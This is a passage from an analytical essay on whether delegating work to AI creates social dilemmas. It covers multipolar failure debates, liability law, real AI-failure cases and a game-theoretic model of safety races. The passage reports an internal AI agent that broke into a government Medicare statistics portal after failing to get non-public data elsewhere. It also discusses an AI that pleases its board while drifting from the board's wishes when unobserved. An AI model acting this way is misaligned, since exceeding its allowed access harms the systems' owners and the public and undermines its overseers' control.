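That result is good for law firms, but it would be terrible if failed talks meant war. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning several powerful AI systems is not enough to address the risk of a catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that people cannot safely leave the AIs to solve this problem. According to the paper, developers will probably be better placed to coordinate on a solution than the more far-sighted AIs that come after them, though they are not certain to find one.

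### Critch and Christiano

The disagreement over how much alignment would achieve goes back at least to 2021, when Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several versions of a story in which companies hand their management to AI because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up the land, water and air that people need.

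AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AIs or companies would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story works only if the AIs are misaligned. He argued that an aligned company could automate as fully, trade as fast, and still give the proceeds to its shareholders, and he asked why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing.

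Critch replied with a story about an AI chief executive that regularly consults its board. The consultations slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that it will serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano thought the AI was simply misaligned, because it kept the board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted.

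Christiano seems right about this version of the story. An AI that drifts whenever nobody is looking is a control problem, which better alignment would fix. Critch's argument is stronger if each AI makes exactly the decisions its board would make, given how fast the rivals are moving, and all the boards still regret the result. The companies are then in the same prisoner's dilemma as the law firms, and no improvement in alignment would help.

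They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep looking after people. Christiano thought the cost was too small to be much of a competitive disadvantage. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one party reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this party's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the decline is very slow. Critch answered that companies interested only in growth would decide faster and cooperate more easily with each other, and that their rivals would end up copying them. This is plausible, but the size of the advantage is hard to estimate, and Christiano kept asking where it came from.

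Another commenter pointed out that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If their AI advisers honestly told them they were about to die, they would have the motive and the means to stop it. The commenter conceded that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

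Another commenter asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't explain the danger to their boards and start brokering a deal with the other companies. Critch also saw a bargain as the way out. But he thought people needed to do much more research on how such bargaining would work, whereas his critics mostly expected well-aligned AIs to work it out themselves.

### Aligned to whom?

In 2025 a similar argument broke out over *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the rough notes whose author expects leaders with truthful AI assistants to avoid disaster. The author disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to let an aligned AI decide if it would decide better. The author thinks the most convincing scenarios in which people lose power require either misaligned AI or a few people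 gaining most of the power. The author thinks everyone could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

The exception for concentrated power is large. If a few owners and officials keep control of their AIs while everyone else loses influence, delegation has served the principals well and outsiders badly. A sceptic who wants to show that private and social interests agree has to account for that case.

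The notes criticise a paper, and one of its authors replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, alignment solves the problem more or less by definition. But if it means doing what the developer wants and handling conflicts tolerably well, people could still lose power.

This author also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may just rubber-stamp its decisions, leaving no human with much real power. If it serves the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. The author compared the first case to the British monarchy, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name but the king has very little say over how the government spends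 it.

One commenter asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Another objected to the comparison with kings, who lost their power through rebellions and executions rather than quiet drift. The comparison does look weak as history, but the question of whom the AI serves also applies to ordinary firms. If a law firm's partners disagree about how much risk to take, "what the principal wants" has no clear meaning until somebody decides who speaks for the firm.

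Another of the paper's authors argued that people could lose power without any misalignment. A leader might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepts this trade puts pressure on the rest, because those who refuse fall behind now and may not survive long enough to benefit from their caution. The same author noted that even leaders who want to cooperate have no clearly correct way to divide the gains, which is the same problem the two office managers had.

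The sceptic who wrote the notes suspected that this story assumed misalignment without saying so, since a leader could hand over to an AI that kept representing the leader's interests. The second author denied this but described a deeper worry. Safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, so that competition stops people from using it even if researchers know how to build it. The AIs in use would then be misaligned, and competition would make the sceptic's first premise false.

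### Would leaders get good advice?

A commenter on the paper's side granted that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to avoid coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today.

The notes' author had already tried to build the best case against their own view, which starts from a similar doubt. AI companies might not sell truthful AI, because it would make them look bad. Customers might prefer to be flattered, and governments might want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Then no AI would give the warning, even though engineers knew how to build one that would. The author found this more convincing than expected but still didn't consider it a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which may make it truthful elsewhere too, and the companies' own employees have strong reasons to want the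 truth.

In the same discussion, the author conceded that advisers are more likely to give enough warning of everyone's death than of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. This matters because most social dilemmas are of the second kind. The two law firms stay in business but earn 1 instead of 3 every year, and no disaster prompts them to meet.

Even with good advice, states might also fail to reach a deal because, according to the notes, they could be unable to verify each other's AIs. To trust a promise from country B's AI, country A's AI would have to inspect that AI's training data and code for anything faked or hidden. Country B refuses because the inspecting AI might pass what it learns to country A. Country B could agree to the inspection if it were able to verify the inspecting AI first, but country A would then have to open up its own AI.

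### What each side must show

Anyone who thinks aligned AI is enough has to explain how the deals between principals would work. The principals must be able to detect and punish breaches, the law must allow the agreement, and they must agree how to share the gains before one of them gets so far ahead that it no longer wants a deal. This is easier to imagine for two superpowers than for thousands of law firms, although no court could enforce a contract between superpowers.

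Anyone who argues that competition can still leave the principals worse off needs to say what a careful competitor gives up, why AI-assisted bargaining can't fix it, and whether the loss happens once or every year. A firm that loses 5% once and then keeps pace with its rival stays 5% behind, while a firm that falls behind by 2% every year is about half its rival's size after 35 years. Christiano's argument assumes something closer to a one-time loss, while Critch's depends on losses that recur, and neither of them had measurements.

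Many uses of AI may not be prisoner's dilemmas at all, so the sceptic could lose this argument and still be right about delegation in general. But when a use is a prisoner's dilemma, a sceptic who relies on AIs to negotiate a deal has conceded that, without a deal, aligned AIs pursuing their principals' separate interests aren't enough.

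## Who pays when a delegated AI fails?

The sceptic's argument depends on whoever chose to delegate bearing the losses from a failure. They bear some losses automatically, as when a law firm's AI misfiles the firm's own archive. When the AI harms somebody else, the firm suffers only if a court, a regulator or its customers penalise it.

### Damages equal to the harm

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard theory. A firm spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h to a stranger. Society's expected cost is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the firm pays h every time it causes an accident, however careful it was. Its expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so the level of care that minimises the firm's expected cost also minimises society's. In the earlier test with four numbers, strict liability moves the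 harm to outsiders into the delegator's own losses, which is what the sceptic assumes.

Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. If the court sets the standard correctly, the firm will meet it, because that costs less than paying for accidents. Courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

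Either rule can produce the right amount of care, but negligence still leads to too much delegation. Suppose an AI agent can take over a job, with a 2% chance of doing $100,000 of harm to a stranger. Having an employee watch the agent costs $600 per job and cuts the chance to 1%. Watching prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth the $600. But a watched job still costs society $1,600, which is $600 for the employee's time plus $1,000 of remaining expected harm. The firm should use the agent only on jobs where it saves more than $1,600.

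Under strict liability, the firm does this. Under negligence, it pays to have the agent monitored and owes nothing for accidents, so a job costs it only $600. It will therefore delegate a job that saves it $700, even though society loses $900. Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence has this effect whenever careful behaviour still leaves some risk. This matters a great deal for AI because much of the dispute is about how much people delegate, while liability for negligence depends mostly on how carefully they do it.

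Negligence also misses any care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. A court can find out whether a lawyer signed off on an AI draft, but it will struggle to find out how closely the lawyer read it.

Victims can also take care, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the two sides' levels of care leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Injurers choose the right amount of activity only if they bear the losses, but then victims don't bear them. One solution is for injurers to pay the state for the harm while victims bear their own losses. A court fine for a false citation works a bit like this, though the fine would have to equal the harm.

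### When the bill is smaller than the harm

Real defendants may not have enough money, and real victims may not sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both problems into one formula. If the firm has assets y, and the victim sues with probability q, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. The firm takes the right amount of care only if q is 1 and y is at least h. Otherwise it takes too little.

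The table applies this to the agent with the $100,000 accidents. It shows the cost the firm itself expects to pay per job. The cost to society is always $2,000 for an unwatched job and $1,600 for a watched one.

| Rule | Assets | Chance of a suit | Cost if unwatched | Cost if watched | Does the firm watch? | Delegates if the agent saves more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 or more | 100% | $2,000 | $1,600 | yes | $1,600 |
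| Negligence | $100,000 or more | 100% | $2,000 | $600 | yes | $600 |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | 100% | $800 | $1,000 | no | $800 |
| Negligence | $40,000 | 100% | $800 | $600 | yes | $600 |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | 40% | $320 | $760 | no | $320 |
| Negligence | $40,000 | 40% | $320 | $600 | no | $320 |

With $40,000 in assets, the firm watches the agent under negligence but not under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves this in general. This result also means no rule in the table is best for everything. In the last two rows, the firm delegates a job that saves it $350 and costs society $2,000.

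A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay what it owes. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are small enough takes no care.

Firms can also arrange to have few assets available to pay damages. An owner can borrow against the firm's assets, so that secured lenders are paid before accident victims, or can sell the firm's future income and pay the cash out to shareholders. AI probably widens the gap between a firm's assets and the harm it could cause, since a small company can now run agents that do the work of a large one.

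A legislator could require firms that use AI to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) examines this remedy, noting that judgment-proof people, who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, engage in harmful activities too often. But a minimum would also shut out small firms whose use of AI is worth the risk.

Even a rich defendant may never be sued. Shavell gives two reasons that apply well to AI: a harm can be hard to trace to its source, and it can be spread over many people. If an AI billing agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $5 each, the total harm is $500,000, but no customer will go to court for $5. Class actions and regulators exist partly to handle such cases.

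Tracing the cause is harder when several companies have shaped the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers or advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve without its user knowing. If the user can't tell whose interests the agent was serving, a stranger harmed by it is even less likely to find out.

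When liability is weak, a regulator can require care in advance. In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Firms that pose little risk then take too much care, and dangerous firms take too little. It is usually best for the regulator to set a somewhat lower standard than it would without liability, and let liability push the more dangerous firms above it. But if defendants are poor enough or suits rare enough, liability adds no benefit beyond the standard.

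Regulation has another advantage if the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't. Firms that underestimate a danger take too little care even if they would have to pay for all the harm it causes. That could easily happen with AI, whose failures are hard for a delegator to predict.

Shavell's (1983) *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* adds the running costs of courts and regulators to the comparison and concludes that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating significant hazards to health and the environment. On this view, courts should handle a chatbot's wrong answer about a fare, while regulators should act before harm occurs if an agent could shut down a hospital.

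### The law as it stands

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket first and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

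This case supports the sceptic, because the company that chose the chatbot paid for its mistake. But Moffatt was unusually persistent and had access to an online tribunal that doesn't require a lawyer. If only one misinformed passenger in a hundred had gone that far, the airline would have paid an average of about C$6.50 in damages for each wrong answer that cost a passenger C$650, which is too little to justify spending much on a better chatbot.

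California has written the tribunal's main point into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A victim who sues for negligence still has to prove negligence.

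The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products, including software and AI, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product must pay for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows it is likely. These rules raise q in Shavell's formula.

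Under the directive, however, the AI's developer usually pays, not the firm that chose to use it, unless that firm has substantially modified the product. The developer can raise its price to cover expected claims, which passes the cost on to its customers. But if every customer pays the same price, a clinic that never checks the AI's output pays no more than one that always does. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's, or claims by companies. The European Commission proposed a second law that would have made it easier to prove fault against both users and developers of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

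### Invented citations

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about lawyers who had cited cases invented by AI. The count leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers and their firm filed a brief full of rulings invented by ChatGPT, then stood by it when the other side couldn't find the cases. The judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names were on the fake opinions. The judge also listed the people such filings hurt. Opponents spend time and money exposing the fakes, and courts lose time they could spend on other cases. Clients may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and the reputations of judges and courts suffer.

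The $5,000 went to the court, not to the airline that had uncovered the fakes. In the New York case mentioned earlier, the lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found the false citations. That comes closer to damages equal to the harm, at least for the other side, but no one charges the offender for the court's own costs.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows how the client can suffer too. One lawyer used AI to outline a brief and passed the outline to colleagues at another large firm, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing that part of the case, found some of the authorities persuasive, looked them up, and found that they didn't exist. The two firms had to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs. Wilner also refused the client's request for more evidence from the insurer, although the client had done nothing wrong.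 If Wilner hadn't looked, the fake citations could have ended up in a judicial order, where other lawyers might have relied on them.

The sceptical argument requires that the expected penalty be large enough to deter firms and that lawyers foresee it. If a firm has a 1% chance of paying a $39,000 penalty for an unchecked filing, the expected cost is $390, which is less than a few hours of a lawyer's time. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing a licence add to that, perhaps by a lot. But lawyers have kept filing invented cases since *Mata* made headlines, so either the expected penalty is too low or many of them don't foresee it.

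### Will insurers pay?

Insurance could bring what firms pay closer to the harm they cause. If an insurer covers all the damage and charges each customer for the risk it poses, even a small firm pays the full expected cost of that damage through its premium. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse firm takes the optimal amount of care if it buys full cover from an insurer that can observe its care.

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. For someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Below some level of wealth, even a cautious person buys no insurance. A person who doesn't mind risk buys it only if their assets would cover the whole loss.

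Insurance also makes people careless if the insurer can't see what they do. Shavell thought insurers would find it harder to monitor behaviour than to check for a physical safety device. With AI, an insurer can confirm that a firm has bought monitoring software but can't easily tell whether anyone reads the alerts.

Some insurers have chosen not to cover losses from AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, drafted an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI, for policies covering company directors and professional errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. But in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors through a company called Armilla, which first assesses how well the AI performs.

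An exclusion should make a large firm more careful, as the sceptic would predict, because the firm has to pay for its own failures. But if a small firm loses its cover and then does more damage than it can pay for, the victims go uncompensated. Armilla's approach seems better for both kinds of firm, if its tests predict how the AI will behave once a firm is using it.

### Four car companies

A careless company can lose business as well as face liability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, was open about its record, and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Tesla's critics accuse it of using its customers as testers. By the time of the essay, Waymo led the market, Uber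 had sold its unit, and Cruise was about to close. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a cause of these outcomes, not just correlated with them.

The robotaxi company Cruise lost far more than the harm done in its best-known crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been open with officials about the dragging. Its owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

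But the state took Cruise off California's roads before customers had much chance to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as small but helpful, but it seems larger than that, since they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. The comparison is good evidence that careless companies suffer when a regulator can see a failure and stop them operating, but weaker evidence that they would have suffered from market pressure alone. Four companies is also a very small sample.

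The loss can also fall on the wrong person within a company, as it did at Uber. In 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

Tesla is the hardest of the four to fit into the pattern. The motorist is the delegator when using its driver-assistance systems. In August 2025 a Florida jury put two thirds of the blame for a 2019 crash on the driver and one third on Tesla. The car, a Tesla on Autopilot, had killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. That was roughly 0.02% of the company's value, then about $1 trillion. Tesla had started its own robotaxi service in Texas two months before the verdict.

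Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after repeated collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, and issued another recall in December because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. After one of its cars allegedly killed a well-known San Francisco cat in October 2025, people called for the company to be taken off the roads. The news site Semafor argued that the public would have been much calmer about a human driver, and that a single death could shut Waymo down.

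If that's true, Waymo may expect to pay more for a failure than the harm it does, and would then hold back too much. Semafor cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, which found that deploying self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting for much better ones. This supports a sceptic's worry about excessive caution, but not the claim that private and social costs match.

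### When customers can't see the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the car companies with social media companies. Social media feeds use AI to choose what people see, and critics blame these algorithms for many social problems. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Neither the market nor regulators did much to hold the companies responsible for the harm.

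They give two reasons for the difference. First, people can usually tell after a crash whether the car failed, and if it did, the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so no single user can show that a feed caused, say, their depression. Second, people have had more than a century to work out what to expect of a safe car. In the early decades of motoring, they didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety at all.

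Shavell's q, the probability that someone who causes harm is sued for it, is close to 1 for a robotaxi crash and close to zero for a harmful social media feed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Hiring software that wrongly rejects applicants looks more like social media, because a rejected applicant rarely learns why. An AI that gives everyone slightly worse financial advice also looks more like social media.

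Even when the failure is obvious, reputation protects customers better than it protects strangers. Moffatt could fly with another airline, but someone who lives near a careless chemical plant and buys nothing from it can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

Holding the delegator responsible can work very well when the failure affects a paying client. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report on welfare compliance for the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte admitted using AI, corrected the report and refunded the last instalment of its fee. Newspapers around the world covered the story. As the delegator, Deloitte bore much of the harm, but only because an unpaid outsider had checked its references.

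Employers can also harm themselves directly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls, but the staff's union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong about the jobs, apologised and reversed the cuts. It could see the queue of callers, and it changed course within weeks. The 45 employees were also harmed, because they spent those weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

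Investors can punish a company much faster, though not always in proportion to the harm. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error about a space telescope. The error hurt nobody, and investors were probably reacting less to it than to the fear that Google was losing to Microsoft, which had announced its own AI search engine that week. If so, Google would have learned to move faster rather than more carefully.

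### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal AI agent at OpenAI, which lacked the usual safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information or patient records.

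The government didn't know about the breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded by 12 August during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare only on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent.

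The agency's staff then had to confirm the flaw, investigate and strengthen the system, some working overnight. The government set up a taskforce and a review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI bore the cost of its own review and was publicly rebuked by Australia's prime minister, Albanese, but it has not yet been made to pay for the agency's work. In September Albanese said an inquiry would look at whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. In November a reporter asked Albanese if OpenAI had escaped charges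 because it hadn't technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly.

OpenAI had enough money to cover the damage, so it wasn't judgment-proof. The weak point was q, because the victim learned about the breach from the company responsible, which had searched its own records. A company that expects to be penalized only for the breaches it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly.

The Australian government's plans seem designed to deal with this. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that laws from 2027 might make reporting such breaches compulsory. The plans announced in November include a new regulator that could heavily penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, breaching safety obligations or refusing independent checks of their models. A large enough penalty for hiding a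 breach would make reporting it cheaper.

Information Age reports that the government's advisers also suggested a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their AI models cause. This is a negligence rule with a criminal penalty, so it should make developers more careful. A developer that takes reasonable steps would still owe nothing under the rule for any harm its models cause anyway.

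In April 2026, Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds threatened action against those that failed to control AI risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). The regulator had found that some relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers. It still expects a bank to manage the risk when a supplier's AI does the bank's work.

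In the cases below, delegators bore much or most of the loss when the failure hurt their own business or a client who could complain. Cruise's losses probably exceeded the harm it did to a stranger, because the state could see the failure and suspend its permits. Delegators bore little when the victims couldn't prove the cause, or when nobody made the company pay for the damage. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has added up all the losses. It also leaves out customers that a delegator wins from its rivals, because courts don't treat losing them as damage. Competitors can therefore still face a social dilemma even if each pays for all the damage that courts recognise.

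| Case | What the delegator bore | What others bore | Delegator's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | Overtime, a public reversal | Weeks of uncertainty for 45 employees | Most |
| Deloitte's report | Part of its fee, bad publicity | The client's time, an academic's unpaid checking | Much |
| Air Canada's chatbot | About C$812 for one passenger | Losses of any passengers who never claimed | Nearly all in this claim, unknown overall |
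| *Lacey v. State Farm* | About $31,100, bad publicity | The client's lost request, the court's time | Much |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000, bad publicity | Time of the other side and the court | Some |
| Cruise's robotaxi | Its permits and eventually the business | A pedestrian's serious injuries | Probably more than the harm |
| Social media feeds | Little | Users, to the extent that the feeds harm them | Little |
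| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | Its own review, a rebuke, possible new laws | Investigation and repairs by the government | Little so far |

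## Can there be a dilemma even if each delegator bears its own failures?

Suppose courts, insurers and customers made every firm pay for all the failures of its own AI. One firm's delegation could still hurt another by winning a contract that the two would otherwise have shared. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which this is the only harm players do to each other. The model is about companies that skip safety work to develop AI faster, so it applies to hasty delegation only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a firm that leaves its AI unchecked also takes a risk to gain speed.

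### A race for one prize

Suppose the players in the model are two law firms, and a bank promises a large contract to whichever first finishes sorting the bank's archive with AI. A firm needs 300 days if it checks the AI's work (the model's SAFE action) and 200 if it doesn't (UNSAFE), so skipping the checks makes it faster by a factor s = 1.5. If the firms finish together, they share the contract. But with probability p, the unchecked work contains an error so bad that the firm loses the contract and everything else it earned from the job, and nobody else bears any of that loss.

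Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, or per day in this example. They look first at short races with a large prize, where a player's other income and costs hardly matter. Let 1 be what each firm earns per day if both are safe, i.e. half the contract spread over 300 days. Then:

- R = 1.
- T = 2s(1 − p), because a firm that is unsafe alone wins the whole contract s times as fast, unless it has a setback.
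- P = s(1 − p), because two unsafe firms share the contract.
- S = 0, because a safe firm always loses to an unsafe one.

Both firms do better with mutual safety when R > P. That means 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

The researchers simulate a population of 100 players to see which behaviour wins out. Occasionally a player compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy whoever earns more. Very rarely, a player tries something at random. In a large population, safe players take over from unsafe ones more easily than the reverse if R + S > T + P. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe would use the same test to choose between the two. Here the condition becomes 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

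With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, which the researchers call the innovation zone, unsafe play is better for both players and the population adopts it. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe play is better and the population adopts it. Between the two, everyone would earn more if all played safe, but the population becomes unsafe. The researchers call only this middle zone a dilemma.

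| Risk p | T | R | P | S | Game | Zone | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 | Deadlock | Innovation | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Dilemma | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Compliance | Safe |

At a risk of 50%, a firm that stops checking while its rival keeps checking gains 0.5, even after allowing for its own possible ruin, and its rival loses 1. So the firms can be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the sceptic is right that delegators bear their own failures.

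### Two different games in the middle zone

The upper threshold describes what an imitating population does. Whether two safe firms would be content to stay safe depends instead on whether T is below R, which happens when p > 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. The game is therefore deadlock below 0.33, a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67, and a stag hunt above 0.67.

At a risk of 50%, then, the firms need an enforced agreement to stay safe, whereas at 70% trusting each other would be enough.

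The compliance zone is also a stag hunt, so firms in it can still get stuck being unsafe. Two firms that are both unsafe at a risk of 90% earn only 0.15 each, but a firm that switched to safety alone would lose the race and earn nothing. In a large population at that risk, safe players start doing better than unsafe ones once they make up about 18% of the total, and they can reach that share if enough players happen to try safety at random. At a risk of 70%, they would need to make up about 82%. Two law firms in a small town have no such population to learn from, so both could remain unsafe.

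The lower threshold falls as the speed advantage shrinks, so delegation can fall outside the innovation zone even though few law firms face a one in three chance of losing everything they earned from a job. If skipping the checks made a firm only 5% faster, s would be 1.05, and the prisoner's dilemma would run from a risk of about 5% to about 52%. A firm that is 5% faster than its rival still wins the whole contract, but if both firms are 5% faster, they gain very little between them. Contests where hasty delegation gives a small edge are therefore more likely to be dilemmas than contests where it makes everyone much faster.

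### What happens to the prize after a setback?

In the model, neither firm gets the prize if the winner has a setback. A real bank, however, would probably give the contract to the other firm, much as the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise.

Suppose the bank does this, and two unsafe firms have setbacks independently of each other. At a risk of 50%, a safe firm facing an unsafe one now earns 1 on average instead of 0, because half the time it takes over the whole contract. Two unsafe firms earn an average of 1.125 each instead of 0.75, because three times in four at least one of them avoids a setback. Each would earn only 1 if both were safe, so there is no longer a dilemma. With s = 1.5, the game is now neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt at any level of risk.

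So the model's dilemma requires that careful firms can't simply wait for careless ones to fail. That could be true if a failure ruins the market for everybody, or if the careful firm closes before the careless one gets into trouble. It is much less likely when customers can easily switch to the runner-up.

The innovation zone also depends on the assumption that a firm can start another job as soon as it finishes one. The model averages payoffs per round, so a prize won in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. If finishing early had no value except for beating the rival, P would be 1 − p, and mutual safety would be better for both firms at any risk above zero.

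More competitors make the problem worse. With N teams, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one rises to

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For five teams and s = 1.5, safe play spreads only when the risk is above 94%. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The incentive to play unsafe is also larger, since a team that does so alone gets the whole prize instead of a fifth of it. This makes playing unsafe alone the better choice up to a risk of about 87%.

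They also tried letting a setback destroy some or all of the safe rival's payoff. In a short race this didn't change the thresholds, because a safe player who is losing to an unsafe one has almost no payoff left to destroy. But the model has no outsiders, so this result covers only harm to competitors.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this line of work, objects that existing models largely assume a winner-take-all arms race. AI development doesn't have to be winner-take-all, and ordinary business use of AI has even less reason to be. For example, if two law firms split a town's wills and house sales, both will still have clients next year even if one drafts faster.

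### Long races

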